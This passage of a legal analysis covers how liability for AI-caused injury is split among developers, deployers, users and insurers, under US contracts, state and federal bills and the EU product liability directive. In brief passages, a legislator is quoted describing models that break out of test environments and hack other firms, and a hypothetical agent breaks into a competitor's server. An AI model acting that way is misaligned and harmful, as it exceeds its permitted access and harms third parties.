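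But it can also greatly affect how much the patient collects. Suppose a juror in the medicines case first puts 20% of the fault on the AI, 24% on the developer, 48% on the deployer and 8% on the patient. Removing the AI's share and scaling up the others gives the 30%, 60% and 10% of the worked example, and the patient collects $4 million under several liability. If the AI's share goes to the developer instead, the patient collects $5.4 million. If it goes to the deployer, the patient collects only $3.4 million, because the deployer still has just $1 million.

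Under joint and several liability, the patient would collect $9.2 million whichever firm took the AI's share. The total would still fall to $7.2 million if all 20 points shifted to the patient.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an injury that cannot be divided. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some harm from hazardous substances. Their results suggest that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a wealthy deployer pay. They accept that the change could be costly for smaller AI companies.

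The proposal may not help the patient in the worked example. The developer is the party with the money to pay damages there, but a developer that only supplied the model may not have "deployed or used" it within the proposal's meaning.

### What developers' contracts provide

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also expect contracts to allocate much of the liability. AI providers cannot anticipate everything that customers will do with their systems, so they are reluctant to accept risks they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian argue that the parties should divide these risks by contract, but that courts and legislatures must first make clear who is liable without one, so that both sides know what they are bargaining over.

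Many deployers accept standard terms with a click. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its models "as is", with no promise that their answers are accurate. The customer has to judge whether the answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

Each side's liability to the other is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic promises to defend customers and pay judgments against them only when someone claims that their authorised use of its services infringed intellectual property rights, so the promise would not cover the patient's injury.

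OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had a similar 12-month limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation, but not that the output would be accurate. A version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. The indemnity for API output again covers only intellectual property claims, and a customer can lose it by disabling or ignoring OpenAI's safety features.

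A developer that releases open weights may have no paying customer. Some developers publish their models under the open-source Apache License 2.0, which disclaims warranties and excludes contributors' liability to the user for damages, including for negligence, except where the law requires otherwise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that answers are accurate | No | No | No |
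| Limit on the developer's liability to the deployer | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | No liability, unless the law requires it |
| Developer covers claims against the deployer | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | None |
| Deployer covers claims against the developer | Claims about its inputs or its violations of certain rules | Claims related to its application, its content or its violations of the agreement | Only liability arising from extra warranties or support that the deployer offers |
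| Developer covers claims for bodily injury | No | No | No |

These terms can change how much each company finally pays. Suppose a solvent deployer pays the patient the full $9 million and asks the developer for its $3 million share. If the deployer had paid $200,000 in fees over the past year, a developer with terms like Anthropic's could argue that it owes no more than $200,000. If that argument succeeded, the deployer would bear $8.8 million, although the jury had put only 60% of the fault on it.

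The limit also applies to the developer's claims against the deployer, because Anthropic's wording protects each party equally. A developer that had paid the patient $8 million might have its $5 million contribution claim limited to $200,000. The limit does not cover indemnities, so the developer could avoid it if an indemnity applied. Under Anthropic's terms, that would require a link to the deployer's inputs or a breach of the specified rules.

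OpenAI's 2025 wording was much broader: the customer had to cover claims related to its own application, even if the customer had broken no rule. A developer with this clause could try to recover the entire $8 million from the deployer, including the $3 million for the developer's own fault. A court or arbitrator might hesitate to read the clause that broadly, because it did not mention OpenAI's own negligence. Colorado has banned some indemnities between developers and deployers.

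Both companies send disputes with customers to arbitration. A jury might therefore divide the fault in public, and a private arbitrator might then decide how much of the damages each firm pays.

An indemnity is also worth only what the firm that gave it can pay. The deployer with $1 million cannot repay the developer's $8 million, even if it clearly promised to.

### Why the patient is not bound

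A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic's terms bind Anthropic, its customer, and their successors. The patient never accepted those terms and may not know which model the assistant uses. Anthropic therefore cannot use the 12-month limit to reduce what it owes the patient.

Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a manufacturer's duty of care has not depended on a contract with the injured person, so a contract with someone else cannot remove it. Gabison and Xian note that the patient can sue any firm in the supply chain if the claim meets the ordinary requirements of tort law.

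A developer's terms can still be evidence of whether the developer reasonably relied on the deployer to warn users. OpenAI's statement about medical use could also help it show that a medicines assistant was outside the intended use, unless OpenAI knowingly kept providing its model to one.

The patient may have accepted a waiver in the deployer's terms when signing up. Under the 1998 Restatement, a waiver would not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. An arbitration clause is a more realistic obstacle, because it changes who hears the claim rather than whether the firm can be liable.

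### Insurance for AI harm

The deployer's $1 million might be its own money or the limit of its insurance. Businesses usually insure against injuries to other people through commercial general liability policies. Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI-related injury because nothing in the policy excluded it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

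Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake many times. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. A flaw in a foundation model could spread further, since many unrelated deployers may have built on it. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

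- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes harms such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a policy's coverage for products and completed work.

The first and third could remove the deployer's cover for the patient's injury. They define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The medicines assistant clearly fits this definition.

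Version (d) would be harder to classify because the exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, but a pharmacist approved the wrong dose. The insurer could argue that the injury began with the AI's answer, and the hospital could argue that it came from the pharmacist's mistake. The hospital may also have professional liability insurance, but some insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies too. Berkley has written one for several types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. That exclusion applies even to a policyholder's failure to recognise content that someone else produced with AI.

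It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought that some insurers would prefer to charge more and keep the business. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that, by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies.

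Policies that do not mention AI provide only limited assurance of cover. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports a warning that unclear wording could lead to disputed claims. Other policies may fill part of the gap. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology errors and omissions insurance could cover liability from software failures, while cyber insurance could cover data breaches involving AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) finds that several kinds of policy may cover AI-related losses. The deployer would need to check that such a policy covers physical injury as well as financial loss.

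Some insurers have begun to sell cover that mentions AI explicitly. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Two months earlier CFC had added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Intellectual property cover would not pay for a medical injury. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover across their main business policies, while American insurers are still concentrating on exclusions.

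The deployer's insurance also matters to the developer. If insurance paid the deployer's full $6 million share, the patient would collect $9 million under either several or joint and several liability, and the developer would pay only $3 million. If an exclusion in the policy left the deployer able to pay only $1 million, the patient would go without the remaining $5 million under several liability, while the developer would have to pay it under joint and several liability. A developer could protect itself by requiring deployers in risky fields to carry insurance that covers injuries from AI. Anthropic's standard commercial terms do not require this.

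## American statutes and bills that set the split

Some legislators want to set the split by statute instead of leaving it to juries and contracts. Colorado has done so for discrimination claims. California has removed one defence that developers or deployers might raise. Broader proposals range from immunity for developers to liability for every firm in the supply chain.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

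Colorado replaced its earlier AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the Act will apply to software that uses personal data to influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Section 6-1-1707 divides liability when such a decision violates state anti-discrimination law. This section would not help the patient in the medicines example, because a wrong dose is not discrimination. The Act leaves product liability law intact and creates no new right to sue.

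Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software unfairly ranks older people lower. A software firm built the tool on another company's foundation model. Colorado law calls the employer the "deployer" and the software firm a "developer". The company that trained the model may also be a developer, but often it will be neither.

Under the section, the court divides liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If the applicant wins $1 million and the employer is 60% at fault, the employer's share is $600,000 and the toolmaker's is $400,000. The section does not let either firm shift part of the blame to the applicant unless existing law already does.

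The section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability," but the text is weaker. It creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law." If another Colorado rule already let the applicant collect the whole award from one firm, that rule would still apply.

The toolmaker is liable under this section only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way that the toolmaker intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these six is enough, so forbidding automatic rejections in its manual would not protect a toolmaker that had advertised them. But if the employer used the ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss, and the toolmaker had never offered it for that purpose, the employer alone would be liable under the section, even if the toolmaker could easily have predicted the misuse.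 Under California's product liability law, by contrast, a manufacturer is often liable for foreseeable misuse.

Developers must also give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring the tool. They must report material updates, including changes to a model's parameters, and keep records for three years. These records could help a court allocate fault, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the duty to keep them.

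### Suppliers that fall outside the Colorado law

A company that makes a component is a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise offered the component for use in a covered decision tool. Even then, the definition excludes a company that did not actually know its component had become part of one. A company that sells a foundation model for general use will often not meet the first condition. A company that promotes its model for hiring software could still be excluded if it did not know the model was part of the particular tool in question.

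The component supplier rule depends on whether the supplier took part in the design, while Colorado's exclusion depends on what the supplier knew. The Colorado test gives a model developer a reason not to ask its customers what they are building. A test that also covered what the developer should have known would remove much of that incentive.

The law also excludes chatbots that answer questions, if nobody offers or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. Such a policy can therefore help keep a product outside the statute, as well as serving as evidence of a warning.

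The definition also excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated firm changes the purpose of that developer's system. If the toolmaker turned a program for summarising CVs into one that ranks applicants, the definition would exclude the program's original developer, even if the bias came from its model. This is hard to justify, given the evidence from the Waterbirds experiment that the effects of choices made in a base model can persist through fine-tuning. But the exclusion would not apply if a change made a ranking tool far more biased without altering its purpose. The original developer would then have to rely on the allocation of fault.

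Since the court divides fault only among developers and deployers, a model supplier outside both definitions seems to have no share. Suppose damages are $1 million and a jury would have assigned 45% of the fault to the employer, 45% to the toolmaker and 10% to the model supplier. If the employer and toolmaker split the supplier's share equally, each would owe $500,000 rather than $450,000. The supplier can still be liable under other state laws, because the Act preserves that liability.

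### Colorado's ban on indemnities

Colorado voids contract terms that would make one firm pay for another's acts or omissions that violate anti-discrimination law. The toolmaker, which owes $400,000, and the employer, which owes $600,000, therefore could not use such a term to shift their shares to each other.

As an exception to the ban, a developer that gave the required documentation can enforce an indemnity against a deployer that used the tool in a way the developer never offered. Both firms can still buy insurance, and the ban does not affect their other contract terms.

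The ban's effect on a clause that limits liability to 12 months' fees is less clear. Such a clause is not called an indemnity, but the ban extends to terms that have "the effect of" holding a firm harmless. The employer could argue that a cap does this for any loss above the limit. The toolmaker would reply that the Act preserves ordinary commercial terms.

The ban also may not cover the toolmaker's contract with its model supplier. It applies to contracts for using a tool in consequential decisions and to other contracts between a developer and a deployer, and Colorado treats the toolmaker as a developer. A model supplier with strong bargaining power might therefore keep an indemnity that the toolmaker could not demand from the employer.

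### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers harms beyond discrimination. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that another firm was at fault.

In the medicines example, AB 316 would prevent both the developer and the deployer from escaping liability by arguing that the model invented the dose on its own. The statute does not determine how they share liability, so the developer could still argue that the deployer's fine-tuning introduced the error.

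The statute's practical effect may be small. Courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway, because an AI system is not a legal person. The statute also still lets a developer make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour. It may have the most effect on jurors, who might otherwise blame the AI, as some participants did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

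### Three broader proposals

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*. It would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their AI products to serve clients. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she argued that predictable standards would encourage safer development. She denied that the bill grants blanket immunity, since developers would have to publish information that helps professionals choose their tools.

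The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would do nearly the opposite by creating a federal product liability claim against AI companies. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. In a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the sponsors argue that society bears the consequences of companies' decisions when the law does not hold the companies accountable.

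The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The institute argues that the developers of the most capable models control the training data, test results and design choices, yet use contracts to shift liability to firms that can do little to test the models.

| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act | Future of Life Institute model bill |
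|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Mainly the developer. A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | The professional remains responsible. Developers are immune if they meet the disclosure conditions | The frontier developer, with any distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause |
| Standard | Careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, if the developer qualifies for immunity | The state's existing tests for defects, with extra factors |
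| Effect of a modification | Removes the developer's strict liability if it was unanticipated, changed the system's use or design, and alone caused the harm | Makes the firm that modifies the product a developer too | Shifts liability only if the developer proves that an unforeseeable change caused the harm |
| Effect on contracts | Bars unreasonable limits on liability and waivers of rights | No specific rule | Voids indemnities that protect a frontier developer |
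| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate; not law | Introduced in the Senate; not law | Proposal; no state appears to have enacted it |

### Whom could the patient sue?

The AI LEAD Act would make the developer the main defendant, whereas ordinary product liability law makes the seller of a finished product liable for its defective parts. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had only used the system as intended. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place and could then seek reimbursement, though that right would be worth little against an insolvent developer.

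These rules suit a company that only uses someone else's AI system. They are harder to apply to the medicines assistant, whose deployer built its own product around the model. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and the assistant is itself an AI system. On that reading, the firm is the assistant's developer and is fully exposed to liability. If a court saw the firm only as a deployer of the model, the firm could leave the case even though its careless prompt had caused the wrong dose. The first reading fits the bill's wording better. Even on the second, the patient could probably sue for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides only conflicting state rules.

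When both firms contributed to the harm, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." This combines two incompatible rules, because liability for a portion normally means several liability. In the earlier $10 million example, the patient would collect $9 million under joint and several liability but $4 million under several liability. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the phrase about a portion, which suggests that the sponsors wanted joint and several liability. A court might still apply that phrase from the bill.

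The Future of Life Institute's bill is clearer on this point. It lets the victim collect from any firm in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause, and lets that firm claim contribution from the others. The court would divide the loss according to each firm's causal role, its part in the defect, its access to information about the risks and how close its actions were to the harm. But these rules apply only if the model is defective. If the model is sound and the deployer's prompt caused the error, the patient would have to rely on the state's other tort rules.

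"Frontier" is broader in this bill than it sounds, covering a model that can work in at least two areas of human thought and that could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. Many general-purpose language models might meet that test, including the one behind the medicines assistant, but a model built and used for one narrow task would not.

The RISE Act would affect only version (d), in which hospital pharmacists check the answers. In version (a), patients use the assistant directly, so no professional evaluates its answers. The bill defines developers to include firms that train, modify or market an AI product, so it could protect both the model's developer and the deployer that sells the assistant. The hospital could still be sued for the pharmacist's negligence.

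The bill doesn't say whether a jury can assign fault to an immune company, and the amount the patient recovers depends on the answer. Suppose the damages are $10 million and the jury would assign 30% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 40% to the hospital. If the immune developer and deployer keep their shares and each defendant pays only its own, the patient collects $4 million. If the court ignores those shares, the hospital owes the full $10 million.

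### What the patient would have to prove

Under the AI LEAD Act, a patient who alleges careless design must usually identify a reasonable alternative design, as the 1998 Restatement requires. The bill makes an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. It also lets a court infer a defect from the incident itself if defects ordinarily cause such incidents and nothing else was solely responsible. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a plain malfunction.

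The bill defines design to include testing, fine-tuning, the choice of training data, and unexpected behaviour that emerges from training. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that developers do not design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because a plaintiff could challenge the process that produced the weights without showing that an engineer chose any particular one.

The patient could also bring a strict liability claim, even if the developer had taken every possible precaution. The bill's requirement to prove an alternative design appears in the part on negligent design and does not clearly apply to strict liability. A sensible lawyer would plead both negligence and strict liability, and the courts would have to decide whether the strict liability claim makes the harder-to-meet negligence test largely irrelevant.

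The bill covers more kinds of loss than most tort claims do, including a customer's purely financial loss when an AI sales agent defrauds them. Its definition of AI is also very wide. It includes software that uses any algorithm to make or assist with predictions and decisions, so a conventional tax program might qualify. This is a serious drafting problem because the bill imposes strict liability.

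The bill may also face Eric Goldman's objection to *Garcia*. According to its findings, the bill creates product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". But if a chatbot's design determines what it tells people, as Goldman argues, Congress cannot settle the constitutional question just by calling the design a product.

The Future of Life Institute's bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects but adds factors for courts to consider. One is whether the developer tested the model in high-risk fields where its use was foreseeable. Failing to test the model on doses would count against a developer that expected medical use. The developer would also have to keep records for six years, and the court could draw an adverse inference if relevant ones were missing. That would help a patient who has no other access to the developer's tests.

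Another factor is whether people could realistically control the model. A control that is impractical to use is not enough by itself. The pharmacist with 48 seconds to check each answer has the authority to reject a wrong dose, but may not have enough time to do so.

In a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect. Deployers would be exempt. A developer that released its weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that derivative models cause. The medicines case would probably not qualify as a catastrophe, so the patient would have to rely on the product liability bill instead.

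A developer loses the RISE Act's immunity if it was reckless or engaged in wilful misconduct, but not if it was merely careless. To qualify, it must publish a model card describing its training sources, tests and limitations, and a model specification that includes its system prompt and the guidance used in training. It can redact trade secrets only if they have no bearing on safety, and must explain each redaction. It must also warn professionals about known failures. After releasing a new version or discovering a new material failure, it has 30 days to update these documents. If it misses the deadline and the lack of an update causes a later injury, it loses its immunity.

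RISE's protection goes well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine, which protects a drug maker only against claims about warnings. Under RISE, a developer that fully disclosed a badly designed model could also defeat a claim about the design. The disclosures would be useful to hospitals but would not give a pharmacist time to act on them. Tschider's concern that companies use human reviewers to absorb blame applies strongly here.

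The bill protects developers only when the professional "exercises independent professional judgment." The patient could argue that a pharmacist who had to approve hundreds of answers in a shift was not exercising such judgment. Developers would resist this argument because their immunity would then depend on the hospital's staffing decisions.

### When fine-tuning shifts liability

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies a system. The change must be deliberate, the developer must not have authorised or reasonably anticipated it, and it must alter the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. Fine-tuning through the developer's own service would rarely meet this test, because the developer has authorised it. A developer that publishes open weights can also easily anticipate ordinary fine-tuning.

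This does not automatically make the original developer liable for every tuned model. A strict liability claim requires that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it. In version (c), if the downloaded model rarely gave wrong doses and the deployer's training made them common, the developer could rely on its original test results. But if a court did not regard the deployer as the developer of its own assistant, the deployer's anticipated but careless fine-tuning might not count as a substantial modification, and the patient might have to sue the deployer under state law.

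The Future of Life Institute's bill is tougher on the original developer. Routine fine-tuning, prompt changes and other modifications the developer should have expected do not shift liability. The developer has the burden of proving that an unforeseeable change caused the injury. If another firm turns the developer's foundation model into a new frontier model, both firms could count as manufacturers of the new model.

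Ramakrishnan's example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model for medical diagnosis tests this approach well. The original developer would struggle to show that the fine-tuning was unforeseeable. Its better defence would be that its conduct did not cause the wrong diagnosis, since the bill imposes joint liability only to the extent that a firm's acts or omissions were a proximate cause. If a court accepted that defence readily, the rule would be less harsh than it appears. Otherwise, Ramakrishnan's fear that developers would stop supplying such projects would be more persuasive.

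### How far contracts could change the result

The AI LEAD Act would prohibit a developer from putting certain terms in its contract with a deployer, such as those that waive rights, close off a legal forum or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the product. A compulsory arbitration clause would probably be unenforceable, at least for claims covered by the Act. A clause capping liability at 12 months of fees would also be open to challenge. Without that cap, the solvent deployer in the earlier example could claim the developer's full $3 million share instead of $200,000.

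The bill does not expressly ban indemnities. A developer could argue that an indemnity does not change its liability to the patient and only determines who ultimately pays. The deployer would answer that an unlimited indemnity defeats the purpose of allocating liability by conduct.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal would void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, including one made after the injury. A developer could still promise to indemnify its customers. Another clause targets contract terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims". A court could read this as voiding limits on damages, or as voiding only restrictions on where a claim is heard and which law governs it. Mentioning damages caps directly would avoid the dispute.

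RISE contains no separate rule for contracts. A hospital might ask the deployer for an indemnity before buying the assistant, but the bill's immunity would apply to any state law claim over an error in professional use. That might block a claim based on the deployer's own promise. Congress could fix this by preserving voluntary indemnities.

### Bills on AI agents that harm outsiders

In autumn 2026, members of Congress turned their attention to AI agents, which can take actions such as running software or sending messages. The victim of a hack by an agent may never have used the product or dealt with its developer or deployer.

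Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). Supporters argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

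A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Her draft focuses on the company that made the agent, whereas Hawley and Murphy also name the company that operates it.

The SAFE AI Act would likewise make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that AI companies should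 not police themselves while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems."

The word "unintended" could cause disputes between developers and deployers. Suppose a deployer tells an agent to collect a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. The developer seems the obvious defendant because neither firm intended the break-in, but the deployer may have given the agent hacking tools or ignored earlier warnings. If the rule made only the developer liable, the deployer would escape liability for its carelessness unless the competitor could also sue it under state law.

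Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. The AI LEAD Act would also allow stronger state rules, so a state could probably enact much of the Future of Life Institute's model bill alongside either. RISE would override those state rules whenever a professional used the product and the developer qualified for immunity.

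## The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has already legislated on many questions that American courts and Congress have left open. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added the 9th by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive that the new one replaces.

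If a model is released in November 2026 and an assistant built on it launches in 2027, the new directive applies to the assistant, but it is less clear which rules govern the model. The developer could argue that the model is an earlier product covered by the 1985 rules, which left room for dispute over whether software was a product.

### Which countries have transposed it

A directive generally binds private companies only after a member state transposes it (writes it into national law). The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and twelve more had drafts. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

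Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, with a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Until a late state acts, a patient there will probably have to rely on its existing law.

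### Both firms are liable to the patient

The directive covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers can't easily argue that it sells a service rather than a product, as it might in an American court. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention AI systems but not models or weights on their own. But a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", so a model inside the medicines assistant should qualify as one.

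Information is still not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. That argument seems weak, because the patient is complaining about how software behaves, and the directive is meant to cover harm that software causes when it runs. Still, the American dispute over design and content could easily reappear in Europe.

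A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning, among other things. The patient does not have to propose a safer design. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer would gain less from a detailed system card than it might in the United States.

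The maker of a finished product is liable for the whole product, including its components. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

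### The component maker's defence

Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product maker's instructions. Section 5 of the American Restatement also protects component suppliers, but it requires the plaintiff to prove that the component was defective or that the supplier substantially participated in integrating it. In Europe, an injured person must show that the model was defective, and to avoid liability on this ground the developer must then prove that the fault lay in the deployer's design or instructions.

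The directive has no separate rule on substantial participation. A developer that supplies a sound model does not become liable as a component maker just because its engineers helped with the assistant. The patient could argue that this work made the developer a manufacturer of the assistant, since the definition includes anyone who "develops" a product. The directive does not specify how much help would be enough.

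A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The manufacturer retains control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that hosts its model remains responsible for flaws that its updates introduce.

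Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge available, not at what the developer knew. A developer that never tested its model on doses could hardly use this defence, because the test was available. Member states can restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany mostly keeps it.

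### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
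- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The test for modified models is very different under the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A provider's duties include documenting its model, but a fine-tuner's duties cover only its own changes.

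A firm that modifies a model can meet the AI Act's test for becoming a model provider without meeting the directive's test for substantial modification, or the reverse. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, which puts the AI Act threshold at 10²⁴. A deployer then spends 10²⁰ operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, teaching the model to answer dosing questions that it used to refuse. The deployer does not become a model provider. But if the developer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment, the change is probably a substantial modification under the directive, because it gives the model a new purpose and a new way to hurt people.

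Suppose another firm spends 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations improving the model's Danish. That exceeds the AI Act threshold, but the change is not substantial under the directive's two conditions if the developer foresaw added languages and the training made the model no more dangerous. It is doubtful that the threshold settles the matter, even though the AI Act is itself a product safety law, because the guidelines use the threshold only to decide who has a provider's duties, and they do not bind courts.

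Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of training can remove a safeguard. The directive's test is closer to what matters to a victim, but it depends on a risk assessment the victim may never have seen.

A deployer that sells its own assistant is the assistant's manufacturer whether or not it modified the model, so the modification rule matters more for a firm that tunes a model and passes it on. That firm can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This defence works well when a firm has replaced a machine's brakes and the defect is in the steering. Fine-tuning, however, can change weights throughout a model, so the firm may be unable to identify an unaffected part. Its best evidence would be a test showing that the original model makes the same error, but a court would have to accept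 that a behaviour can count as a "part".

### If the patient cannot tell who caused the error

To win against the deployer, the patient has to prove that the assistant was defective and caused the injury. The patient does not need to trace the error, because the deployer is liable for the model it built in. To win against the developer as well, the patient has to show that the model was defective.

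Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who wants the developer's test results has reason to sue the developer too.

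If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose a thousand times too high might also count as an obvious malfunction, but one that is 20% too high probably would not.

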